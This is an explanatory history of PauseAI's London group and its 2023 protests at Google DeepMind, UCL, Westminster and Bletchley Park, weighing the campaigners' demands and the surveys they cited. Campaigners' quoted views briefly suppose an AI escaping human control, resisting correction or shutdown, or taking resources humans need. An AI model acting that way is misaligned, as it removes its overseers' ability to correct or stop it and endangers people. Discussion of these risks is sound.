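# PauseAI in London: how the group began and its first protests in 2023

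## How PauseAI began and who started it in London

PauseAI is an international volunteer movement that calls for a halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. Its London group began in May 2023, when a handful of volunteers protested outside the King's Cross offices of Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. Over the next six months, PauseAI organised further protests in Westminster and at Bletchley Park, where the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The London group is now PauseAI UK, the movement's British chapter.

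### GPT-4 and the open letter

The American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model, in March 2023. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write essays and produce working computer code. Engineers make such a model in a training run, one long computation on thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, so anyone who wanted to slow AI down had only a few companies to approach.

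Late that month the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to a pause quickly. Models already in use could stay in use. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 33,000 people signed, according to Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*.

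Max Tegmark of FLI argued that no technology executive, however well-intentioned, could stop alone against the wishes of shareholders, but that public pressure on the whole industry might let them all stop together. Street protest follows fairly naturally from that argument, although FLI itself had only published a letter.

### Why some people feared extinction

OpenAI and DeepMind were both trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, including AI research. In *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023), Joseph Miller, one of the London protesters, described what might follow. An AI might start to improve itself, the improved version might make a smarter one, and the cycle might advance AI faster than humans could. People in the field call this "take-off".

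The danger then depends on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend. If nobody solved it before a take-off, people would face a system more capable than they are, with no dependable way to correct it or switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about AI risk, expected that if anyone built such a system under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die".

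Plenty of specialists thought that far too strong, and opinion varied widely in the surveys that campaigners cited. Alistair Stewart, the main London organiser, told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, that 48% of AI experts in one survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly grave harm. Elsewhere he cited a 2021 survey of 44 researchers who worked on AI risk, whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%. People who choose to work on a danger tend to rate it highly, so the second figure is a weaker guide to opinion across the field. Both surveys recorded opinions about a technology that did not yet exist, but they show that some experts shared the protesters' worry.

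At the end of May, after the first London protest, hundreds of scientists and the heads of leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". PauseAI (2023) made this statement the focus of its press release for a London protest the following month.

### Meindertsma's proposal

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, first became worried about artificial intelligence after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He was chief executive of Ontola, a software firm, and had earlier co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving people in public decisions. In May 2023 he put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he "couldn't ignore the existential risks from artificial intelligence any longer". He seems to have kept the post at Ontola,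 since he again appeared as its chief executive a year later.

The movement's first request to governments was for a summit. In a press release for a protest in Brussels on 23 May, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not stop voluntarily because doing so would put their competitive position at risk, and that a single country had a similar reason not to go first. It concluded that governments had to meet to agree on a pause together.

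PauseAI's fuller proposal includes an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Developers could train general AI systems only if they could guarantee safety, and release a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities.

This goes well beyond the FLI letter, mainly because the pause has no end date. Meindertsma told Greenberg (2024) in the podcast interview *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* that FLI had asked for six months, while PauseAI wanted a pause on the largest models until developers could make AI "provably safe". By that he meant a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

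Much of his worry came from his own work. He estimated that hackers pay around $100,000 for a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's makers have not yet found. If AI cut the price to a few cents, attackers could use new flaws at once, while defenders would still need weeks to repair their systems.

Greenberg immediately saw that an AI that can find flaws in software can find them for a defender or a thief, so it is hard to see what a proof of its safety would consist of. Meindertsma conceded that he did not know how to build a provably safe system or exactly how to define one, and he was not convinced that anyone could. He argued instead that politicians can lift a pause whenever they choose, but nobody can undo the arrival of superhuman intelligence. That is a fair argument for stopping, but a company would still not know when it could start again. Greenberg pointed this out too, and Meindertsma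 accepted that his proposal was "a bit vague".

His fiercest opponents were the "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. He summarised their case as saying that AI poses no catastrophic risk, and that it would be better for everyone to have a powerful AI than for a few people to control one. He called the first claim hopelessly naive. He thought a world where everyone had a powerful AI would be unstable, since one owner might use an AI to disable all the others.

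The Londoners probably held their first protest a few days before PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, held his in Brussels. PauseAI's list of past protests begins with Google DeepMind in London, from 19 to 22 May, followed by OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and then Brussels. Kahn, writing on 24 May, also reported that the DeepMind picket had started "earlier this week". However, PauseAI describes the Brussels protest as its first public action, and Meindertsma told Greenberg the same. He may have been thinking of the first protest he attended himself. The Londoners started in the same month as Meindertsma, rather than joining an established organisation.

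### Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller

Stewart was 27 and studying for a master's degree in political science and ethics at University College London (UCL). He listed animal ethics, preventing suffering, AI governance and civil disobedience as interests on his profile at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to find the most effective ways to do good. He was already interested in protest when he turned to AI, and his writing reflects that.

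After the FLI letter appeared, he asked on the forum why nobody was taking direct action to win the pause it called for. His examples, most of them from the British climate movement, ranged from pickets and lawful mass protest through strikes, roadblocks and office occupations to the sabotage of computing equipment. His theory was that disruption brings publicity and outrage, which force people to think about a subject they had ignored, and that this eventually changes what governments are willing to do. He also thought a halt to AI might be easier to win than a halt to new fossil fuel licences, because AI companies were fewer and perhaps less powerful than fossil fuel companies.

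Stewart quoted sceptics who replied that experts agree more carbon dioxide is bad but do not agree that AI will kill everyone. They also objected that even a clumsy climate policy cuts some emissions, while a clumsy AI policy might do no good. Stewart answered that people need not believe in extinction to support a moratorium, since AI could cause other global catastrophes, and that the risk of incompetent policy was a reason to demand competent policy. He also considered whether one well-meaning government might pause and leave AI development to worse ones. To address this, he proposed a movement that pressed many governments at once, which is close to Meindertsma's case for a summit.

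He went on to organise some of the milder actions on his list. In his plan for the DeepMind protest, he promised a "wholly lawful, legal and non-arrestable" event on the public pavement, with an informative and even humorous tone.

In October, Stewart told Foot that his concerns had, if anything, grown stronger. He talked about job losses, disinformation, governments using AI for surveillance on a totalitarian scale, and an AI takeover. He said that "a sense of fear and injustice" moved him more than optimism or pessimism. Foot called him "one of the founders of Pause AI in this country".

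Miller was 23, and Foot described him in May 2023 as an AI research engineer. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, lists him on its page *Joseph Miller* as a former research engineer and credits him on a study of KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. The researchers beat KataGo by tricking it into serious blunders, without playing Go better than it did. They took this as a sign that even superhuman systems may fail in surprising ways. Miller later began a doctorate at Oxford in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, according to South West Londoner's *Pressing pause on AI*. He is now the director of PauseAI UK.

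The evidence that Stewart was the initiator is stronger than the evidence for Miller. PauseAI's plan for the first protest lists only Stewart as organiser and contact, misspelling his surname as "Steward". The evidence for Miller comes from press reports. Foot found both men at the stall, and Valentine Jones, in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* (February 2025), credited them with launching the first PauseAI protest in Britain.

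### A shared name and local volunteers

The ties between London and Utrecht were loose. PauseAI (2023) published the plan for the DeepMind protest on its website and told people to read its code of conduct before coming. Stewart was to print the movement's logo on a two-person banner. He also took on the press release, forum posts, stickers and badges, and copies of the FLI letter to hand out. He asked people to make their own placards from cardboard. He did not plan to print placards in bulk, partly because nobody yet knew which messages worked best. Anyone who wanted money for printing could speak to him, though it is unclear where that money would come from.

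Volunteers in other cities worked in much the same way. For a protest in Melbourne that June, PauseAI (2023) directed people to an Australian channel on its server on Discord, a group chat service, and to a separate chat workspace called AGI Moratorium. Meindertsma managed the website and social media accounts, while local people chose their targets and ran their own events.

Stewart had just organised PauseAI's protest at DeepMind when, on 24 May, he helped to organise another at UCL, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking. He told Kahn that his group at UCL was not affiliated with PauseAI, although it shared many of the same goals. He may have used the PauseAI name only for particular events. The movement's own list supports this reading, since it includes the UCL protest with the note "not officially PauseAI".

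The London volunteers also had help from the Campaign for AI Safety, a separate group whose updates came from Nik Samoylov. The Campaign tested slogans on the public, bought billboards, ran a competition for students to draft a moratorium treaty and answered government consultations, including British ones. Stewart's plan pointed protesters to the results of its slogan tests for ideas. In its first weekly update on the forum, the Campaign reported that "God-like AI" had tested poorly, especially with older people, and that the spelling "godlike AI" did better. "Killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" caused more concern, but fewer people agreed with messages that used them.

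The Campaign's other contribution was publicity. Samoylov (2023) advertised PauseAI's London protest of 29 June to the Campaign's readers, with a sign-up link. In the autumn, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) did the same for the Bletchley Park protest. Before the summit, it also ran a few billboards in London to call for a pause. There is no sign that it organised the London protests or directed the volunteers.

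### The legal position

No founding date or founding document is known for a separate London organisation in 2023. The group began with its first protest. During that year's London protests, PauseAI as a whole was a set of people who had agreed to use a shared name and website. Its Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, also known as PauseAI Global, was not founded until 13 February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*.

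PauseAI UK later operated as a division of PauseAI Global, which paid its staff and other expenses. By June 2026 the movement was becoming a federation of national chapters, each a separate legal entity that raises its own money. PauseAI UK became one of those chapters, and PauseAI Global could fund it only until the end of June. Under the new structure, national groups decide national strategy, and the international body manages the movement's main website and social media accounts.

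## The first protests: Google DeepMind and University College London, May 2023

Stewart planned his first protest as four sessions over a long weekend. Volunteers would stand outside Google DeepMind's building on Handyside Street, King's Cross, from noon until 2pm on Friday 19 May. On the Saturday and Sunday they would spend two hours a day at Tobacco Dock in Wapping, outside Effective Altruism Global, a conference for the effective altruism movement. They would return to DeepMind from 5pm until 8pm on Monday 22 May. In the plan on PauseAI's website, he aimed for up to 30 people and hoped to set a precedent for a regular, possibly weekly, protest.

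He chose DeepMind in order to put social pressure on it and other AI companies. It was an easy choice in London because the company was trying to build AGI and protesters could lawfully stand on the pavement outside. The session times would also have let them meet staff going out to lunch or leaving for the day.

Stewart saw the conference at Tobacco Dock as a place to find recruits. Many early AI safety campaigners came from effective altruism, so people attending were likelier than most Londoners to know the argument already, though Stewart did not explain why he expected to find recruits there. He needed the help, since only two people had marked themselves as going on one online notice for the protest, and two more as "maybe", though others may have signed up on Facebook.

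Stewart wanted "respectful, cooperative conversations" with DeepMind's employees and with passers-by. He thought speeches were more likely than singing or chanting, and suggested that people might wear attention-grabbing costumes. His suggested slogans included "Solve alignment first" and "We killed off the Neanderthals; will AI kill us off?" He also proposed a global referendum on AI, which he marked as more controversial.

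### Two versions of the demand

In the plan on the website, the organisers called for a moratorium on AGI development. In an event notice for the same four days, they called for a global moratorium on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the threshold in the FLI letter.

People could already use GPT-4, so a company about to train a clearly better model would have struggled to deny that the demand applied to it. But the organisers did not say how to measure "more powerful", for example by the computation used in training or by test scores. This version of the demand was also stricter in the short run, because it would have stopped models that nobody regarded as AGI.

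"AGI development" is harder to define. DeepMind could have replied that its next model was nowhere near AGI and carried on training it. A stricter reader could have applied the phrase to most of the company's research, because AGI was its goal. But "Don't build AGI" is short enough for a placard and names what the protesters feared.

Like Meindertsma's proposal, neither version had an end date, and the organisers did not say who would decide that researchers had solved alignment.

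### The stall on Handyside Street

Foot's report for the *Camden New Journal*, a local newspaper, is the only known eyewitness account of the protest. Two campaigners, Stewart and Miller, had set up a banner and a table with academic papers and chocolate brownies. They stressed that they were not targeting only DeepMind. Two people is far fewer than 30, although others may have left before Foot arrived.

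Stewart talked mostly about the speed of AI progress. He said that a few years earlier people had expected AI as intelligent as humans to be decades away, and now some spoke of years or even months. For that reason, he thought AI was "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change". He added that the economy was not set up for the disruption AI was already causing.

He also borrowed an argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had described social media algorithms as "humanity's first contact with AI". Stewart thought people had lost that encounter, and he blamed it for polarisation, echo chambers, addiction, poor mental health and a loss of trust in information. The systems companies were now developing could be far more powerful. This argument is useful for persuading passers-by who find extinction far-fetched, because it does not depend on a take-off. However,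 it works only if the algorithms caused all those troubles, and it leads more naturally to rules on how companies use AI than to a halt in its development.

Miller said that AI becomes more fun and more useful as it becomes more dangerous, until "at some point it goes the other way". If he was right, people could infer very little about the safety of later systems from their good experiences with chatbots. That also makes his claim hard to test in advance. Miller relied on experts here, and compared AI with climate change, which specialists had raised concerns about before the public started to worry.

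Foot could not get a comment from DeepMind and quoted its website instead. The company described its staff there as "responsible pioneers" and asked how to build systems that invent new ideas "but also reliably behave in ways we want", which is roughly the alignment problem. DeepMind and the protesters therefore agreed that there was a problem to solve, but disagreed about whether the company should keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

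The newspaper ran the story on 26 May, with a reference to *Terminator 2* and an AI-generated picture of a robot editor. Foot let the campaigners explain their views, but also wrote at some length about jobs, including the telecoms company BT's plans to cut 55,000 workers.

### Which protest came first

Foot did not date the visit, but wrote that the BT story had dominated the news that day. BT appears to have announced the cuts on Thursday 18 May, which suggests that Foot visited the Friday session. Kahn placed the start of the picket in the following week, which fits the Monday session better. Protesters were probably there on both days. The only evidence for the weekend sessions outside the conference is the plan. Nobody seems to have published a headcount for any session except the one that Foot visited.

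The London protest came before the Brussels one on either date. PauseAI announced the Brussels protest for 11:45 on Tuesday 23 May, so the London protest would have been earlier even if it had only begun on Monday evening. The order in PauseAI's list of past protests is therefore almost certainly right, and the movement's claim that Brussels was its first public action is wrong.

San Francisco has a closer claim to the first protest, since volunteers there protested at OpenAI on Saturday 20 May. London came first in the movement only if the Friday session went ahead, which Foot's report makes likely. The headline in Foot's newspaper made the much bigger claim that it was the "first ever" demonstration against artificial intelligence, with "first ever" in quotation marks, but Foot gave no evidence for this.

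### Sam Altman at University College London

On 24 May, two days after the last planned session at DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in a 985-seat auditorium at UCL. He was on a world tour, meeting developers, students and heads of government, and was due to have dinner with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that evening. The queue stretched up several flights of stairs and down most of a city block.

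It passed "a half-dozen young men" with signs, by Kahn's count. The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* described "a handful". The two reports roughly agree, so about six is a reasonable estimate. That is still three times the number Foot found at DeepMind, and this time the protesters had an audience of hundreds and several reporters.

They were also louder. One protester used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex and risking humanity for the sake of his ego. This was quite different from the informative and humorous tone Stewart had planned for DeepMind, although Kahn also saw the protesters stop chanting to talk thoughtfully with curious people.

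The protesters' demands varied here too. One sign read "don't build AGI", and a leaflet was titled "OpenAI: stop trying to build AGI". Stewart told Kahn that the protesters wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment". He was less specific with The Verge, asking for "some kind of pause or moratorium on advanced systems". OpenAI could meet the leaflet's demand only by giving up its main goal, whereas the pause Stewart described to Kahn would end if the research succeeded.

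Another protester, Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who worked on solar geoengineering and existential risk, argued that it did not matter whether Altman's promises were true. If Altman was exaggerating, he was promoting systems that already did enough known harm to justify stopping them. If he was right, and OpenAI was building generally intelligent systems, the dangers were far greater. The second half of this argument is stronger, because someone who worries about biased or unreliable systems might reasonably want companies to fix them, or governments to regulate them, without wanting all development to stop.

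Other critics of OpenAI thought that talk about superintelligence was the problem. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Verge that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future". West wanted attention on existing harms, such as faulty predictive policing and racially biased facial recognition. Her objection applies equally to a protest with signs about AGI. Stewart seems to have been aware of it, since he talked to Kahn about jobs, bias, misinformation and polarisation before he mentioned existential threats.

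Inside, Altman received what Kahn called "a rock star reception". He said he had once expected superintelligence to be a single, extremely capable system, which would be very dangerous. He now expected people to use billions or even trillions of copies of increasingly powerful tools, and thought superintelligence would emerge partly from the science people did with those tools. He wanted global rules for the very largest systems, and wanted them treated at least as seriously as nuclear material. But he called alignment "a technically solvable problem", and said he was more confident of that than he had been a few years before.

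Altman came out afterwards and talked to the protesters for about a minute, according to Stewart. They discussed OpenAI's approach of developing more capable systems and the guardrails for them at the same time. Stewart did not necessarily reject Altman's picture of a prosperous future, but thought there was "too much uncertainty" to leave it to chance. He came away "slightly more worried than I was before", because he did not know what made Altman think the approach would work. Neither report includes Altman's account of the exchange.

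Kahn mentioned the picket at DeepMind and immediately afterwards reported Stewart's denial that his group was affiliated with PauseAI. Readers could hardly have guessed that Stewart had also organised the picket. Anyone who counted two separate groups of protesters in London that week would have overestimated how many people were involved.

### Where the survey figures came from

The 48% that Stewart quoted to Kahn comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at one of two large machine learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 17%. The respondents were experts in building AI systems, but most had no particular expertise in forecasting or AI risk.

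The researchers had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Stewart correctly cited the share who put at least 10% on the worst outcome, but that figure leaves out much of the disagreement. The median answer for that outcome was 5%, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero. On average, respondents gave 14% to the worst outcome and 24% to the best.

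PauseAI made a stronger claim in its press release for Brussels, saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would mean "the end of humanity". It asked whether readers would board an aeroplane if half its engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. Whether the survey supports this claim depends on which question is used. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from people failing to control AI, and their median answer was 10%.

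The second question describes only one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its answer should have been lower. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, since different people answered each question, or that the more detailed story may have seemed more believable. Either way, the respondents had no settled number in mind, and they lacked the kind of evidence that aircraft engineers can get from tests and crash records.

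Some researchers also suspected that AI Impacts' funding had influenced how it framed its survey questions on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the group had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the effective altruism movement. Funding alone does not show that the answers were wrong. In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The protesters could fairly have quoted that figure too, though wanting more safety research does not imply wanting a pause.

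The other figure was in Stewart's list of possible slogans for DeepMind, which included "30% chance of bad outcomes from ASI" (artificial superintelligence), credited to AI safety researchers. Neither Foot nor Kahn mentioned seeing it on a placard. It probably came from the small 2021 survey that Stewart had cited elsewhere. A researcher sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied. The recipients included people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but no respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

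The first question was how likely it was that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The second was how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the averages about 30% and 40%, so the slogan could have come from either question. Stewart elsewhere gave a median of 32.5%, which matches neither median, and he may have relied on a summary that combined the two questions.

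"Bad outcomes" is also a loose description of what the survey measured. As one respondent pointed out, a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best possible one. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. One reader commented that the results provided very little information about the actual risk, and asked people not to cite the survey as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom.

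## Taking the demand to government: Westminster and Bletchley Park, June to November 2023

On 7 June 2023, two weeks after the protest at UCL, the British government announced that it would host an AI Safety Summit in the autumn. For the rest of the year, PauseAI's London volunteers took their protests to governments instead of AI companies.

Nobody in the group seems to have explained the change publicly, but PauseAI's press releases from that summer suggest some reasons. By July, as PauseAI complained, "not one AI company" had done what the FLI letter asked. Britain could also raise the subject with other governments at the summit it was hosting and at the UN Security Council, which it presided over in July.

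Ministers had been cool towards the FLI letter. On 30 March, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would seek a six-month pause through the Security Council, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Foreign Office acknowledged in April that Britain would need to adapt how it regulated AI. On the same day Paul Scully, a technology minister, praised DeepMind and mentioned doubts that some of the letter's signatures were genuine. He added that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government", according to Parallel Parliament.

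That was true of the letter's main request, but its fallback was a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to pause. They had not agreed by June, so it made sense to ask ministers next.

The first Westminster protest was in Parliament Square on 8 June, the day after the summit announcement. The only known record is an entry in PauseAI's list of past protests, which gives the date and place. There is no known news or photo agency report, so the demand and turnout are unknown. The volunteers may have planned the protest before they heard about the summit, since a day is little time to organise one.

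### The Office for AI, 29 June

PauseAI called its next protest for 4pm to 6pm on Thursday 29 June, outside the Office for AI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on Parliament Street. This protest had a clearer purpose. The volunteers wanted the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to pause the development of "more dangerous AI systems in the UK" before the summit. They did not say which systems counted as more dangerous, and they had dropped the GPT-4 threshold they used in May.

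Sunak had just introduced an AI Safety Taskforce with an initial £100 million of public money. He had chosen Ian Hogarth to lead it. That spring, Hogarth had written a *Financial Times* article titled "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI". But PauseAI quoted a tweet in which Sunak said the taskforce would "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". The protesters called this a dangerous strategy and the wrong message to send to the countries coming to the summit.

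Sunak's two aims conflict less if "capability" partly means the government's own expertise. Officials cannot test an advanced model without people who understand how such models work. But a government that wants its AI industry to grow faster will find it awkward to ask other countries to slow down, as the protesters rightly pointed out.

PauseAI lists the protest among those it has held. No headcount or press report of it has come to light.

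### Could a national pause lead to a global one?

The June protesters claimed that the first country to pause would set a precedent and make a global pause "far more likely". In July PauseAI repeated the argument it had made in Brussels, that competition keeps companies and countries from stopping alone, so governments need a treaty.

The point about companies has good support from the government's own side. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and Sunak's representative for the summit, gave evidence to MPs a week after it ended, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He told them that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He thought this had worked only because OpenAI had no significant rival, and that when it finished its next model, the commercial pressure to release it early would be "very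 large". Clifford was talking about releasing models rather than training them, but a company that stops training also risks falling behind its rivals.

The claim about a precedent is hard to reconcile with the point about countries competing. If they are competing, a British pause gives the others a small advantage, and they have no obvious reason to give it up. Britain could also do little alone. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the few companies able to train models on the largest scale were all in the United States, London or China. A British pause would have covered DeepMind, but its owner, Google, might have done the work in another country.

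The protesters partly anticipated this. They argued that it would be a huge step "even if only the UK and the US" paused until the summit. A pause that included the US would have covered most of the leading companies outside China, and it would have lasted only about four months. This was a far more useful proposal than a British pause alone, though Sunak could deliver only the British half. A short pause is also a weak precedent, because a country can accept a four-month delay without being willing to accept an indefinite one.

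They also made a more modest suggestion, that Britain could draw up concrete safety requirements before the summit for other countries to follow, since it had, they said, an unusual concentration of AI safety experts. This avoids most of the difficulty, because other governments could adopt good rules without anyone having to fall behind first.

A government can also promise to pause if others do. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, took roughly this position in January 2026. According to a speech in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. PauseAI UK now makes a similar argument. In 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, objected that a pause would leave AI for other nations to exploit. Joseph Miller replied in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that "no serious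 advocate" wanted Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally, and called for an international agreement instead.

In June 2023, the volunteers asked Sunak to act before other countries did, though they did not ask him to shut down the industry. Miller's later position is easier to defend, but it also makes it easier for a government to do nothing, because each country can wait for the others.

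### The Foreign Office, 13 and 18 July

Two weeks later, PauseAI called a protest outside the Foreign Office in King Charles Street from 4.30pm to 5.30pm on Thursday 13 July, and another at the same time on Tuesday 18 July, the day of the Security Council's first meeting on AI. On both days the demand was for the Council to impose a global pause on the largest AI training runs.

This was the most precise demand of the year. An inspector could in principle look for a large training run, unlike "AGI development", because such a run needs many chips. But the volunteers did not say how large a run had to be for the pause to apply.

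They described the Council as one of very few bodies where countries could form such a treaty. The Council normally passes resolutions rather than writing treaties, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Its advantages are that the United States and China both have permanent seats and that its resolutions can bind every member of the UN. If both countries had wanted a pause, the Council could have quickly made one binding, but either country could have blocked it.

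PauseAI was also unimpressed by Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador who held the Council's presidency. She had told a press conference that "artificial intelligence is not itself an actor", which PauseAI took as a sign that officials lacked technical expertise and underestimated the risks. One sentence is weak evidence for that, but the protesters did disagree with her, because they most feared an AI that acts against people's wishes, whoever is using it.

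While the protesters were in King Charles Street on the 18th, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, was chairing the meeting in New York. He agreed with them on one important point, that countries urgently needed to shape the governance of AI together. "AI knows no borders", he said in *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*. He also warned that AI could help states and other groups to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and could upset the military balance between countries.

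His remedy was different. He wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and by "secure" he meant safe and predictable by design. He listed the international bodies already working on AI and promised that the summit would consider how to reduce the risks through coordinated action. He did not mention a pause. He said the gains to humanity would "surely be immense" and finished with Shakespeare's lines about catching the tide at the flood, which urge people to act while they have the chance.

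The press releases for the two protests were almost identical. On the day of the second, PauseAI (2023) posted that it had taken place during the Council's meeting, which is some evidence beyond the plan that it went ahead. The post began with "We're not letting up in London!", which suggests that the protest on the 13th went ahead too. PauseAI gave no turnout for either protest, and no press coverage of them has been found.

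### Parliament Square, 21 October

PauseAI's list shows no London protest for the next three months. The group planned to meet in Parliament Square Gardens at 2pm on Saturday 21 October as part of an international day of protest. The other locations were San Francisco, Boston, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. Foot reported the day before that the London organisers expected their "biggest protest yet" and would call for a "global moratorium".

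*Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI, set out the fuller demands. It called on governments not to allow companies to build a superintelligence, on guests at the summit to put safety before economic growth, and on companies to say publicly that they supported a pause in principle, even if they felt unable to stop alone. This last request fits the argument about competition much better than asking one company to stop, because a company can support a joint pause without losing anything to its rivals.

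The organisers wanted regulations and limits on hardware to apply before training starts, because it is very hard to stop a new capability from spreading once it exists. A reader on the forum asked why they were not protesting against chip development instead. One of the San Francisco organisers answered that limits on computing power were the most immediate way to deal with the next models, but that governments would have to track chips to enforce them. As chips improve, a training run of a given size needs fewer of them, so a fixed limit becomes easier to break in secret.

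In London, Stewart was a little more hopeful than he had been in May. He told Foot that he was "slightly more optimistic about the politicians", and that the government seemed to be taking the issue seriously compared with other administrations. He added, "Our job as protesters is to be saying we are not doing enough." He seems to have meant this as a description of the protesters' role as much as a judgment of Sunak. He also complained that companies were not developing AI transparently enough, and worried about courts using AI to decide sentences.

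Scully, the minister who had answered the question about the FLI letter in April, spoke for the government in Foot's story. He praised the AI Standards Hub, which the government had set up, and Britain's commitment to "safe, ethical, and responsible development". As in April, he did not address the case for a pause.

What happened in London on the day is poorly documented. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) wrote afterwards that the international protests had gone ahead, with speeches, but did not describe the London one. Nobody seems to have published a London headcount. The only attendance figure is from San Francisco, where one attendee estimated 30 to 40 people and already knew about 80% of them.

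The campaigners believed they had the public behind them. In a British poll by YouGov and Control AI, another campaign group, 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. But a petition for a global moratorium, which the Campaign for AI Safety promoted to its British readers that autumn, closed after six months with 145 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*. It needed 10,000 to get a reply from the government.

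### Bletchley Park, 1 November

By the time the summit opened, the organisers knew it would not produce a pause. According to PauseAI (2023), Clifford had said that "pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls". He had set out the government's more limited hopes in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*. He said there was no shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI, or of what to do about them, and that the summit could begin to build one. He also argued that governments needed the skills to test models themselves, because companies could not "mark their own homework".

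Someone who held these views could reasonably call a pause premature, because countries that do not agree on the danger are unlikely to agree on a costly remedy. But the same ignorance was PauseAI's main reason for wanting a pause. It pointed out that the predicted date for the first AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months. A forecast that moves 21 years so quickly is a poor guide to the true date, but it supports the claim that governments could not count on having plenty of time.

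PauseAI responded with its broadest demand of the year, an "immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development", where "frontier" means the most advanced general systems. In the press release for the same protest, it asked for an immediate ban on creating a superintelligent AI. Under the ban, a company could have kept training better models for years, as long as none of them was superintelligent, but the pause would have stopped its work that day. Meindertsma welcomed Britain's leadership but did not see "the level of urgency that it deserves".

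The protest on Wednesday 1 November is the only one of the six that a journalist is known to have described from the scene. Rowley (2023) covered it for the *Islington Tribune* in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*. Rowley described rain, road blocks and high metal fences, and could not get close enough to the park to see the grass. Tens of police officers patrolled on foot, on bicycles and on horseback. The protesters' placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". Rowley did not count the protesters. PauseAI says that *New Scientist* also covered the event.

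One protester, Kabir Kumar, told Rowley of his eight-year-old sister, "I would like her to live to become an adult", and said he did not think the world was on track for that. He expected that an AI smarter than humans would either take the resources people need or not care whether the planet stayed habitable. It might, for example, start a nuclear winter to cool its servers. That example is odd enough that it may distract from the argument, which depends only on the AI being powerful and indifferent to people. Sunak came out from behind the fences and warned that it was "important not to be alarmist".

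DW's *AI* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster, cited a British government statement that delegates had discussed in closed sessions whether to pause the next generation of models. Yoshua Bengio, who was advising at the summit, told DW that companies should have to show that their models were safe before building them, which is close to PauseAI's proposal.

The governments agreed to much less. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared statement about the risks of frontier AI. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that nine companies also agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release, though the agreement had few details. Clifford acknowledged to MPs that the declaration was not a treaty, and that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow"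 if they no longer liked the testing agreement.

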